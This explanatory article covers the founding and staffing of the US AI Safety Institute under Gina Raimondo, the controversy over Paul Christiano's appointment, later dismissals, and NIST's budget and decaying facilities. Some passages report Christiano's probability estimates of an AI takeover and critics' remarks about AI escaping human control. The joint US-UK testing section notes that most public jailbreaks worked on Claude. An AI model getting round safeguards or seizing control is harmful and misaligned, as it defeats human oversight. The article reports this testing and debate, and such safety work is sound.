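# Gina Raimondo and the building of the US AI Safety Institute: appointments, staff and money

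## The institute and the people Raimondo chose to run it

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) was a small federal body that tested advanced AI models and published advice on making them safer. Gina Raimondo, President Joe Biden's Secretary of Commerce and a former technology investor and governor of Rhode Island, set it up in 2023 and 2024 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. Its scientists develop measurement methods and write standards, which companies mostly adopt by choice, and it does not regulate anyone. It had done a good deal of work on AI before then, including the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use the technology.

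The institute's first tasks came from Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. He directed NIST to write a series of documents, some within 270 days. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, described them in a July 2024 interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which published it as *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). The documents included guidance on secure software development, a plan for international work on AI standards, a supplement to the Risk Management Framework for generative AI, and advice on detecting and labelling synthetic content. Biden also required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, about ten times what the largest models then on the market had used, and to report their safety tests on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, a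 different Commerce office, was given this compulsory part, while the institute was given the voluntary part.

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute at the US embassy in London in November 2023, while visiting for the first global AI Safety Summit. TIME reported that Harris promised "rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use" and that the British government announced its own institute a day later. Kelly said the American institute's three jobs were testing new models before release, writing guidance and doing research. She conceded that this combination was unusual for a government body and said it was the reason for choosing NIST, where research had long fed into standards. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the non-profit Humane Intelligence, also liked the choice, telling VentureBeat that NIST's people were career employees and so "not at the whims of whoever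 is in power".

The people in these jobs could not compel companies to cooperate. The institute could test a model only if the developer provided it, and companies could legally ignore its guidance.

Harris's announcement also came without a budget. The president asks Congress for money each year, but Congress can ignore the request. Congress can pass an authorization, a law that establishes a body and its duties without funding it, and must pass an appropriation to provide the money for a fiscal year, which runs from October to September. The institute had neither an authorization nor an appropriation when Harris announced it, and its start-up money came to $10 million.

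### Seven appointments

Raimondo filled the senior posts in two rounds. On 7 February 2024 she named Kelly and Elham Tabassi in the department's release *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. On 16 April she added five more people, and the department described their duties and careers in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. In the table below, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time.

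| Leader | Post | Came from | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | White House National Economic Council | Run the institute and coordinate with AI work elsewhere in government |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | NIST's Information Technology Laboratory | Lead the main technical programmes, including research, guidance and model evaluations |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | Alignment Research Center, a non-profit he founded | Design and run tests of frontier models for capabilities that matter to national security; advise on reducing the risks |
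| Mara Quintero Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Commerce's Economic Development Administration | Manage staff, decisions and operations |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | University of Southern California | Shape the strategy and explain it to outsiders |
| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Stanford University, on leave | Bring in the views of civil society groups |
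| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Work with foreign institutes and standards bodies |

Two of the seven came from the White House and two from the Commerce Department, counting Tabassi, the only one who came straight from NIST. Latonero had worked at NIST earlier, on the Risk Management Framework. Reich is a political scientist who writes on ethics and technology. Russell, a social anthropologist by training, had spent more than a decade running programmes for the government's defence and intelligence research agencies. Only Christiano came from the small field of AI safety research.

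Kelly was a lawyer and policy adviser with no technical training in AI, but Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, called her "a driving force" behind the executive order whose tasks the institute now had to carry out. Her closeness to the order was an asset while Biden was president. She had also helped build a start-up from its first funding to its sale. She told CSIS that the new post combined the two experiences, because she wanted the institute to move like a start-up and still be able to call on the rest of the government.

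At OpenAI, Christiano had pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer. It was one of the first safety techniques for large language models and became a standard part of building them. He had then founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems in line with human interests. A project he launched there to test companies' frontier models from outside later became a separate organisation, METR. So he had already built, privately, something close to what the institute was supposed to become. Some NIST employees reportedly objected to his appointment before Raimondo had announced it.

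Christiano's and Tabassi's job descriptions both included evaluating models, but their duties seem to have differed in scope. Tabassi was responsible for the whole technical programme, and Christiano for the tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### Raimondo's reasons

Raimondo publicly defended her choices mostly with general praise. "We need the top talent our nation has to offer," she said in April, and she called the five new arrivals "the best in their fields". Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was a little more specific, telling Axios that hiring Christiano showed that the department was serious about handling AI risks in a "sensible, neutral, and balanced way".

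A better argument for expert staff is that the institute had little power. It had to persuade companies to hand over unreleased models, and they had little reason to do that for people who would not know what to look for. A regulator can demand documents and impose fines even if its staff are average. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Kelly at CSIS, said that when the big AI companies first promised the White House they would allow outside testing, he wondered who in the government was qualified to do it. Kelly pointed to Christiano in reply. Raimondo does not seem to have made quite this argument, but it follows from what she said about the institute's powers.

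In an NPR interview on 22 May 2024, *Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo says "Congress needs to act" on AI*, host Ari Shapiro asked Raimondo whether the institute had any power to stop companies from doing things that experts believed harmful. "Ultimately, Congress needs to act," she replied. She said her department was working on "the science and the technical aspects" and on standards, and that any fine or criminal penalty would need a new law. Addressing the science before the law is defensible, because nobody in 2024 had settled tests for the dangers she was worried about, and a legal limit is hard to enforce if nobody can measure whether a company has crossed it.

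In the same interview, though, she promised more than the institute could deliver, saying it would test "all of the most sophisticated models before they're released". Ten weeks later, Kelly told CSIS that such testing would begin in the coming months. The institute later signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and by November it had published its first joint pre-release test with its British counterpart. That was quick for a body whose director had been in post for nine months, but it fell far short of testing all of the most sophisticated models, and the rest would be tested only if their developers agreed.

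Raimondo made the case most fully that November, when the institute hosted its foreign counterparts in San Francisco. In her *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*, she called for governments to "rapidly advance the science of AI safety" and said that a little over a year earlier no government had a major programme for doing so. She said the institute was "not a regulator" and would help the industry, because people adopt a product sooner when they trust it and good voluntary testing might spare companies heavier rules later. But she also said, "If we can't certify an AI system is safe, it shouldn't be released." The institute could not certify a system in any binding sense or block its release, but it was the part of the regime she wanted that she could build without Congress.

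Speed and talent were also the reasons for putting some of the institute in California. NIST is headquartered in Gaithersburg, Maryland, far from the companies that build frontier models and from most of the people who know how to test them. In May 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the institute had "recently established a Bay Area presence" and would use it "to recruit additional talent". In July Kelly told CSIS that the institute was recruiting researchers from MIT and Stanford. Pay was the obvious difficulty in recruiting. Raimondo later admitted in San Francisco that government work "isn't as lucrative as the private sector" and appealed to her listeners' sense of its importance.

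The number of staff is harder to establish because the department's announcements introduced the leaders but gave no total for the people below them. The British institute, by comparison, had dozens of technical staff by mid-2024 and about £50 million a year to spend, according to Allen.

### Departures and the dismissals of 2025

Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order almost at once. The institute survived the revocation, but Kelly, its director, announced on LinkedIn in early February that she was leaving, a year after her appointment. She wrote that the institute's future was "bright". Insurance Journal noted that the new administration had not made its plans for the institute clear. The institute's staff were not part of the American delegation to that month's international AI summit in Paris.

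On 19 February, news outlets reported that NIST was about to dismiss most of its newest employees. Axios' *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, put the number at 497 and concluded that the institute was "gutted". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) gave the figure as "as many as roughly 500". Its sources, also anonymous, said that some employees had received verbal notice but that officials had not yet decided how many people to dismiss. NIST then had about 3,400 employees, according to Fortune (2025), so the plan would have removed roughly one in seven.

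The institute stood to lose a far larger share of its staff because it was so new. The plan covered probationary employees, who have recently joined the government or moved into a new post and are much easier to dismiss than established staff. Nearly everyone at the institute was on probation. The five leaders whom Raimondo named in April 2024 had been there for ten months at most, and the people recruited after them for less. Chowdhury had been right that career employees at NIST enjoy some protection from politics, but they earn it over time, and Raimondo had hired her people too late for most of them to have it. Even experienced officials were not necessarily safe, since a transfer can put them back on probation.

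The actual cuts were much smaller. On Monday 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, according to sources who spoke to Axios (2025). Of these, 42 worked in the offices that distribute semiconductor manufacturing subsidies under the CHIPS and Science Act, and none were technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gave a similar total, though one dismissed employee claimed that two-thirds of the CHIPS staff had gone. A federal court in California had recently ruled that the government's central personnel office had no authority to order agencies to fire people, and the office had revised its guidance to say that it was not requiring dismissals. That may explain some of the gap between 497 and 73.

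Neither figure includes a separate count for the institute. If Axios's sources were right that no technical staff lost their jobs, the people who tested models were still there after 3 March, and it was premature to conclude in February that the institute was finished. Some of its administrators may have been among the 31 dismissed outside the CHIPS offices. The threat itself may also have hurt the institute by encouraging people with good offers elsewhere to take them, but that is a guess.

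The institute continued, and in June 2025 it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration chose a former Anthropic researcher but reversed the decision within days, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Chris Fall took the post instead and resigned three months later, as the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios on 20 July. By November the centre was "tiny", had lost more staff and still had no permanent leader, with the head of NIST standing in, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

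Christiano, the most contested of Raimondo's appointments, stayed much longer than Kelly. He remained under Trump and became a senior technical adviser at CAISI. On 9 September 2026 he joined the board and the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Accounts differ on whether he had left the government by then. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) referred to his government role in the past tense. The OpenAI Foundation said he still held it and would recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from "all model evaluations". The foundation is better placed to know, and he would need to recuse himself only if he were still in the job. Under those terms, he kept a government post but gave up the work Raimondo had hired him to do. By 16 November, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) introduced him as head of the Alignment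 Research Center and listed the institute among his previous employers.

Raimondo has talked a great deal about AI since leaving office, mostly about jobs. Her biography at Brown University still says she "stood up the U.S. AI Safety Institute", but the published accounts of two of her longer discussions of AI in 2026 do not mention it. In April she warned of rapid layoffs and argued against copying European regulation, in remarks reported in Axios' *Raimondo charts moderate AI lane, leaves door open to 2028 run* (2026). In June she and Eric Holcomb, a Republican former governor of Indiana, founded RAISE US, a non-profit that prepares workers for an economy changed by AI. She explained the decision in a talk at Harvard in November, covered by The Harvard Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026). In 2024 she had left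 the penalties for unsafe AI to Congress, but at Harvard she said she had "almost no confidence that the federal government will do anything" about AI and employment before a crisis, because Congress tends to wait for one.

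## The dispute over Paul Christiano's appointment

In early March 2024, more than a month before Raimondo announced Christiano's appointment, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that staff members and scientists at NIST had threatened to resign over it. Citing "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation", all anonymous, it reported that the choice had come directly from Raimondo. One source alleged that officials had rushed Christiano through the hiring process without anyone knowing until that day. NIST employees were reportedly outraged because they feared that his association with effective altruism and its offshoot, longtermism, would compromise the institute's objectivity.

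VentureBeat did not say how many people had threatened to resign, and its wording could describe two people or fifty. It also did not say that its sources worked at NIST, and someone elsewhere in the Commerce Department or on the staff of a congressional committee could have had "direct knowledge of the situation". The reporter quoted no letter, email or named employee, and had no reply from Raimondo, Kelly or Christiano by the time of publication.

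No NIST employee appears to have resigned publicly over the appointment, though a quiet resignation would be easy to miss in an agency of about 3,400 people. Neither the department nor anyone at NIST seems to have confirmed or denied the story on the record. A week later, The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* went further and described "a mutiny brewing". Some people at NIST probably were unhappy, since named critics outside the agency were making similar complaints that month, but "mutiny" goes well beyond the evidence.

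### Effective altruism and Christiano's estimates

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Longtermism, which the philosopher William MacAskill popularised, prioritises the long-term future of humanity. If future people matter as much as present ones, and there could be vastly more of them, preventing human extinction is worth great effort even if extinction is unlikely. Many longtermists consider advanced AI one of the more likely causes. By 2024 effective altruism had a poor reputation in Washington and elsewhere, partly because a jury had convicted one of its best-known donors, the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. Critics also complained that its wealthy believers were drawing attention away from already measurable AI problems, such as bias and misinformation.

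VentureBeat wrote that Christiano was known for his ties to effective altruism and longtermism, but did not describe the ties. His research record is easier to check. He has a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley and ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, which worked on making models behave as people intend. Companies use his best-known work, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in ordinary products, so its usefulness does not depend on any view about the far future.

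Christiano had also published estimates in 2023 of how badly AI might turn out. In the table, "powerful AI" means AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% |
| AI systems that humans built take over (part of the 22%) | 15% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover (part of the 20%) | 11% |
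| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

The outcomes overlap, so adding the percentages gives no meaningful total. One reader found the percentages confusing enough to collect diagrams of them in *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*.

The press mostly cited a figure of 50% instead. When Raimondo announced the appointment, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Christiano had given "a 50/50 chance" when asked on a podcast whether AI could end in doom. That is close to his 46% estimate, but more than half of the 46% covers futures in which AI never takes over and people make some other irreversible mistake. The Daily Beast described the figure as a 50/50 chance of AI "wiping out humanity". But Christiano put the chance that most humans would die at 20%, and by "most" he meant more than half, so his estimate for extinction must have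 been lower.

Christiano told readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% the next. He wrote that only the 15% estimate had much to do with his day job, and he did not recommend deferring even to that.

Even the correct figures are alarming. A one-in-five chance that most people die is an extraordinary thing for a government official to believe, and a NIST scientist who had read the original post could reasonably have been as worried as one who had read only the headlines. But how firmly Christiano held the belief also matters. In replies to readers, he said he had little sympathy for people who were confident either that the danger was real and hard to fix or that it was not. That is a good attitude for someone who designs tests, although his beliefs could still affect which tests he thought worth designing.

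### The speed of the hiring

VentureBeat called the post "non-political", and NIST's scientists had some reason to object if a cabinet secretary had chosen who would fill it. When a senior official decides quickly, colleagues have little chance to see whether the best-qualified person got the job. However, neither VentureBeat nor its sources alleged that anyone had broken a hiring rule, and Raimondo was open about her part in the appointments, announcing all seven leaders herself. The press does not seem to have reported similar complaints about the four people she named alongside Christiano, which suggests that the objectors were more concerned about him than about how he was chosen.

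Divyansh Kaushik, who worked on emerging technologies and national security at the Federation of American Scientists, defended the speed of the appointment. He wrote on X that if NIST could hire someone quickly, it "should be celebrated not frowned upon", because the executive order's "aggressive timelines" required it. The dates support him, since Biden's 270-day deadline fell on 26 July 2024, only 101 days after Raimondo announced Christiano's appointment. Companies were struggling with the same timetable. In January, trade groups used the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition Multi Trade NIST Extension Request* (2024) to ask for at least 60 more days just to comment on NIST's tasks under the order.

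Members of Congress had worried about haste at the institute before Christiano's name came up. On 14 December 2023 six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, about the institute's plan to fund outside research. They wrote that the work "should not be rushed at the expense of doing it right" (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). They asked NIST to award the money transparently and brief them on how it would do so. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) also described the letter as a bipartisan request for details of funding and oversight.

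VentureBeat, drawing on Politico's reporting, linked the letter to a possible grant to the RAND Corporation, a large think tank with ties to effective altruism and technology billionaires. NIST had not announced a competition for the money. According to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023), RAND had also played an important advisory role in shaping the executive order. A grant could therefore have paid RAND to work on tasks it had helped define. The committee's press release does not mention RAND, and the passages it quotes are about research quality and openness in general.

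The letter concerned grants, so it is weak evidence against a hiring decision three months later, but it helps explain the reaction. Anyone already suspicious of RAND would have seen the quick and apparently secret choice of a man with ties to the same movement as part of a pattern. The deadlines gave Raimondo a good reason to move fast, but she could still have told NIST's scientists whom she had in mind and why. If VentureBeat's source was right that nobody knew, not telling them was an avoidable mistake.

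### Measuring dangers that have not happened

The scientific objection is more serious, and the six House members made it under their own names. They wrote that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential" and had not improved through criticism from outside experts, and that researchers in the field disagreed even about its definitions. They thought good tests of whether AI systems could be trusted might take years to develop, and that NIST should hold the people it funded to the same standards as other federal researchers.

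On 18 March 2024, shortly after VentureBeat's story, 21 organisations wrote to Raimondo, including the American Civil Liberties Union, Consumer Reports and the Union of Concerned Scientists. The Center for Democracy & Technology published the text as *Civil Society Letter to Secretary Raimondo* (2024). The groups called the evidence for existential risk "in many ways speculative" and asked that attention to this risk not compromise NIST's "track record of scientific integrity". They wanted NIST to keep working on harms that people were already suffering, such as racially biased medical treatment and arbitrary decisions about welfare benefits. They also argued that testing before release and continued measurement after it would help against both kinds of harm, so work on present problems would prepare NIST for later ones.

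The groups did not mention Christiano. They wrote that they appreciated NIST's effort "to quickly onboard experts" on the new risks, so their letter is weak evidence for the complaint about speed. They cited the House members' letter to support their claim that the research was weak, so the two letters are not fully independent.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, was harsher. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023), she argued that regulation needed grounded science about real harms. In a newsletter essay, *"AI safety" is AI hype* (2024), she attacked a government-commissioned report that had warned of AI-assisted weapons and of AI escaping human control. She wrote that the first fear assumes AI would help an attacker much more than a web search or a library would, and that the second assumes language models "are about to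 combust into consciousness". Her argument applies to the work Raimondo hired Christiano to do, though she was not writing about him or NIST.

Her point about weapons is good, and it is also a reason for testing. Researchers can have people try a task with a model and with a search engine, and see whether the model helps more. Her point about consciousness is weaker. A program that pursues a goal and resists correction could be dangerous whether or not it is aware of anything, and Christiano's estimates do not depend on awareness.

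Kaushik saw both sides. He told VentureBeat that the executive order specifically asked for work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified". That seems generous, because Christiano's expertise was in machine learning and testing models, and he would need to work with biologists and chemists. Kaushik also said that NIST had always done "highly grounded" measurement, that testing general-purpose models for hypothetical risks was "uncharted territory", and that he understood the scientists' apprehension. He hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it drove out NIST's best people.

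Christiano's other supporters said less about the science. Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, told Axios that he was "precisely the caliber of expert we need now", and Cuéllar praised the appointment as a sign of balance. Both statements came with an announcement that the department gave exclusively to Axios, so they show only that Christiano had respected backers. Locascio told the U.S. Department of Commerce that the new leaders would help to establish "the measurement science" for safe AI. Her endorsement was the most relevant because she ran NIST, but she also worked for Raimondo.

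Much of the disagreement is about calibration. NIST's fire researchers burn furnished rooms in a laboratory to learn how a fire would spread through a building, so the agency already tests for events that have not happened. But those researchers can compare their results with many real fires, while nobody has a record of AI-assisted epidemics to compare with a biology test. A tester can measure quite precisely whether a model answers laboratory questions correctly without knowing how much a higher score raises the chance of an attack. Such tests can meet NIST's standards if the people who run them claim only to have measured the accuracy of the model's answers.

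### The institute's agreements, guidance and tests

The institute's 2024 publications allow a rough check on the fear that it would lose its objectivity because of Christiano. On 26 July, the last of the 270 days allowed, the department released the institute's draft guidance to help developers evaluate and reduce the risk of people misusing their models. Outside experts could then criticise the draft before NIST settled the text, a kind of scrutiny the House members had found lacking in the field.

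A month later the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, it would receive major new models before and after their public release and work with the companies on measuring and reducing the risks. Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reports that it would also give the companies feedback on safety improvements. The agreements were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. That may have threatened the institute's objectivity more than anyone's philosophy did, because a tester who depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to soften criticism of it.

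The American and British institutes then tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed by OpenAI's o1. According to their technical report on Claude (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), staff first tried their tests on a practice set of tasks and fixed anything that was limiting the model's performance. In many tests, the model worked as an agent. It received a task and a list of software tools, proposed a command, saw the result and tried again until it succeeded or ran out of steps. The testers gave the same tasks to older models for comparison. The main scores below come from NIST's summary of the Claude report, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and from the o1 report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024).

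| Test | Model | Score | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | Claude | 32.5% | 35% |
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | o1 | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level (UK) | Claude | 36% | 29% |
| Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level (UK) | o1 | 46% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | Claude | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering (UK) | Claude | 66% | 64% |

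In biology, Claude scored well below human experts on most of the multiple-choice research questions. With access to specialist software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The testers also tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, and most of them worked. The institute was evidently willing to publish results that Anthropic would not have liked.

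Several of the differences in the table are too small to mean much. The two institutes printed a standard error with each result, which is the standard deviation of the scores across tasks divided by the square root of the number of tasks. For Claude's 32.5% on 40 challenges, that is √(0.325 × 0.675) ÷ √40, or about 7 percentage points. Claude solved 13 challenges and the best older model solved 14. The o1 result, 18 against 14, is stronger evidence of a difference but still uncertain. In that test, o1 had ten attempts at each challenge, and experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read its attempts to judge how realistic the tasks were.

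The work is cautious, and both technical reports include a warning that the results do not show whether a model is safe to release. The testers did make one choice that favoured finding danger, tuning their agents to work especially well with Claude so that they would not underestimate any lead it had. They disclosed this, and also that they had spent far less than human labour would have cost, which could make the models look weaker than they were. Christiano's job was to design such tests, but the institutes published these under their own names, and how much he shaped them is not public.

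The 21 organisations' worry was better founded than the anonymous objectors'. Neither set of tests covered bias in medical treatment, benefits or policing. The institute's best-known results in 2024 were all about newer risks, although Biden's order had asked for tests of those risks and other people at NIST worked on bias.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, took up the scientific complaint in July 2025. He said the Biden administration had used the institute to run "x-risk evals", meaning tests for existential risk, and that "we kind of lost our way there". He wanted NIST to return to measurement science. His description does not fit the published tests well, because none of them tried to measure the chance of human extinction or of an AI takeover. The closest one tested whether a model could improve other AI models, which companies also want to know for commercial reasons.

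## NIST's buildings, budget and capacity to do the work

Kelly had justified the choice of NIST by its long record of turning research into standards. But the agency's buildings had leaking roofs and unreliable power, and Raimondo had known about their condition since at least May 2021. At a hearing that month, members of the House Appropriations Committee asked her about a $500 million backlog of overdue repairs and the poor conditions that she and some of them had recently seen in Gaithersburg. She replied that the problem was "very much on our radar, and top priority", according to the National Academies' *Technical Assessment of the Capital Facility Needs* (2023). By February 2023, nine months before Harris announced the institute, the backlog was $834 million, according to Federal News Network's *Leaky roofs, power outages are symptoms of deferred maintenance at NIST*.

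### The condition of the campuses

The National Academies, which advise the government on science, did the study for NIST after Congress had told the agency to commission one. A committee of twelve toured the campuses in Gaithersburg and in Boulder, Colorado, and interviewed researchers. It also reviewed a condition score that NIST's facilities office calculates for each building:

condition score = 1 − (cost of needed repairs ÷ cost of replacing the building)

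The Commerce Department expects research buildings to score at least 90% and most others at least 80%. A building that would cost $100 million to replace and needs $15 million of repairs scores 85%, which is too low for a laboratory but high enough for an office. 63% of NIST's research facilities and 69% of its other facilities fell short of the department's standards.

The department set these standards itself, and they are strict enough that a building can fail without being close to ruin. But the score also misses many problems. An old laboratory in perfect repair, for example, may still have no way to control humidity. The committee found that only one of the 11 laboratory buildings in Boulder could support precision measurement.

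Much of NIST's work is so precise that dust, dry air or a small change in temperature can spoil it. In Boulder, low humidity ruined radiation sensors intended for two national laboratories, and staff lost three months before they installed home humidifiers in the room. A roof leak there soaked an electron microscope. After six months of repairs it seemed to work again, but hidden corrosion then started a fire that destroyed it. A replacement would cost about $2.5 million. In Gaithersburg, heavy rain and a broken water main from the 1960s buckled the walls around a balance that had helped scientists redefine the kilogram.

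Accounts differ on how much working time staff lost because of this, although all are based on the same interviews. In its summary, the committee wrote that staff had reported losses of 10 to 40%, typically 20%. When it presented the study in February 2023, it gave 10 to 40% as its own estimate for technical staff overall. *Study Sounds Alarm on Decaying NIST Facilities* (Thomas, 2023) reports that a committee member, Eric Dillinger, told NIST's advisory panel that the agency was losing 25% of its research capacity. The 25% figure is the midpoint of the range and higher than the typical answer. AIP, the physics organisation that published Thomas's article, later described the range as the share of working time that research staff lose.

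The committee's figures came from researchers it met during laboratory visits, and it does not seem to have timed anyone's work. Researchers in the worst rooms probably said the most. A loss of 20% fairly summarizes the answers, but it is a poor estimate for NIST as a whole, especially for staff who work mainly at computers.

The committee endorsed a recovery plan that would cost $420 million to $550 million a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least 12 years. Of that, $300 million to $400 million a year would go to construction and major renovation, and $120 million to $150 million to maintenance. For 2023, Congress had provided $130 million for maintenance and nothing for new construction on NIST's own campuses.

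The Washington Post connected the condition of NIST's buildings with AI in an investigation published on 6 March 2024. The newspaper interviewed more than a dozen people, including current and former NIST employees and Biden administration officials, some of whom spoke anonymously. They described black mould, leaks, floods, repeated blackouts, unreliable internet connections and very few staff, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's summary of the investigation. James Fekete, who had run NIST's applied chemicals and materials division, said he and his colleagues would "tarp up the microscope" when they expected rain. Kent Rochford, a former acting director, recalled dust, buckets under a leaking roof and dehumidifiers from Home Depot.

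Both men had left those jobs by the end of 2018, and Rochford had also sat on the National Academies committee, so the Post's evidence about the buildings was partly old and not fully independent of the earlier study. The reports of poor internet and thin staffing were more relevant to AI, but the Daily Caller's summary includes no numbers for either.

### The 2024 cuts

Congress then cut NIST's budget for 2024. The amounts below, in millions of dollars, come from Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2024), slides by a NIST official. An earmark is money that members of Congress direct to a particular project, usually outside the agency.

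| Budget line | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programmes | 890.5 | 857.2 | −3.7% |
| Construction and maintenance at NIST | 130.0 | 87.8 | −32.5% |
| Manufacturing programmes | 212.0 | 212.0 | 0% |
| Total without earmarks | 1,232.5 | 1,157.0 | −6.1% |
| Earmarks | 394.8 | 303.0 | −23.3% |
| Total | 1,627.3 | 1,460.0 | −10.3% |

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wanted more money for NIST, argued in *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025) that a cut of over 10% had caused "major operational challenges" for the agency's AI work. NIST's total funding did fall by that much, but more than half of the lost $167.3 million was earmarked money that NIST would have passed on to universities and other outside bodies. Losing it did little direct harm to the agency's own research. Excluding earmarks, the cut was 6.1%.

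NIST's buildings were the worst affected. Of the $87.8 million for construction and maintenance, $54.6 million went to costs that recur every year, leaving $33.2 million for repairs. The repair backlog had passed $1 billion, and at that rate NIST would need about 30 years to clear it, even if nothing else needed repair.

The laboratory budget also had to support the new institute. The administration had drafted its 2024 request before Biden signed the executive order, and it had set aside only $5 million for AI research, according to Government Executive's *Can NIST get it all done?* (2024). NIST planned to move up to $10 million of existing laboratory money to the institute. If the institute used all of it, the amount left for every other laboratory programme was:

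$857.2 million − $10 million = $847.2 million

That is $43.3 million, or about 4.9%, less than the previous year's $890.5 million. The institute accounts for less than a quarter of the drop, and Congress's cut for the rest. The 4.9% probably overstates the loss to other work a little, since NIST was already paying for some AI research from its 2023 budget and would have had to carry out Biden's order even without an institute. But it also ignores inflation, which would make the loss larger.

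Locascio, NIST's director, told the House Science Committee in May 2024 that because of budget problems the agency had frozen hiring, taken on fewer students and postdoctoral researchers and cut back some programmes, according to *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* (Taylor, 2024). The committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, praised NIST's AI work but worried that new duties would "end up taking focus away from core NIST programs".

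The freeze does not seem to have fully covered the institute, because in the same month the Commerce Department was promoting the institute's Bay Area office as a way to recruit. An exception would make sense given the deadlines in the executive order, but it may also have given NIST's other scientists a reason for resentment unrelated to Christiano or effective altruism.

### Whether decay and cuts held back AI testing

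These troubles could have crippled the institute, or they could have mainly affected physical laboratories that its staff never used. For the tests they published in 2024, the staff needed computers, a reliable network, skilled people and a company willing to provide the model, but not a room with steady humidity.

British officials had already learned that such tests require little equipment. They first asked companies for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the companies refused. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) recounts that the officials then realised they could do the testing they wanted through a chat interface. Testers can do this from almost any office with a good connection, including one in San Francisco.

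The Biden administration gave differing answers on whether the state of NIST's buildings affected its AI work. In March 2024, the White House answered the Post's investigation by citing a statement that the AI work was "not being carried out in any of the facilities described". In May, Locascio told Congress that the degraded facilities were hindering NIST's growing responsibilities, "from AI to quantum science and beyond". Both had an interest in their answers, since the White House was defending Biden's order and Locascio was asking for $311.5 million for buildings.

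The examples in her written testimony, *Examining NIST’s Priorities for 2025 and Beyond*, support the White House more than her own claim. She described ruined microscopes, power failures in an electronics laboratory and a radiation calibration service that had stopped working. She mentioned AI only in a request for faster computer networks. TIME wrote in January 2025 that the institute was in "moldy offices in Maryland and Colorado", but did not say which of its staff worked there.

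The condition of NIST's buildings also disrupted some of its computing work. Its testing of companies' face-recognition software is probably its closest precedent for the institute, and the National Academies committee found that maintenance on old electrical equipment halted this testing for a month every year. Physics Today's *Urgent measures are needed to shore up NIST’s crumbling facilities* reports that hot water pipes at the Gaithersburg headquarters failed 13 times in the 11 months ending in February 2022, flooding 40% of the offices and affecting 85% of the staff. A year later, Locascio had been out of her office since November, and she told the advisory panel that she was "camping out in different places".

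Nobody seems to have identified an institute test that a leak or power cut delayed. The institute's staff published their first results in November 2024, after the worst of the decay had become public and during a lean budget year. This record better fits the view that the damage fell mainly on physical laboratories. The buildings may have hurt recruitment, as the National Academies committee warned they would across NIST, but the institute could offer researchers jobs in San Francisco.

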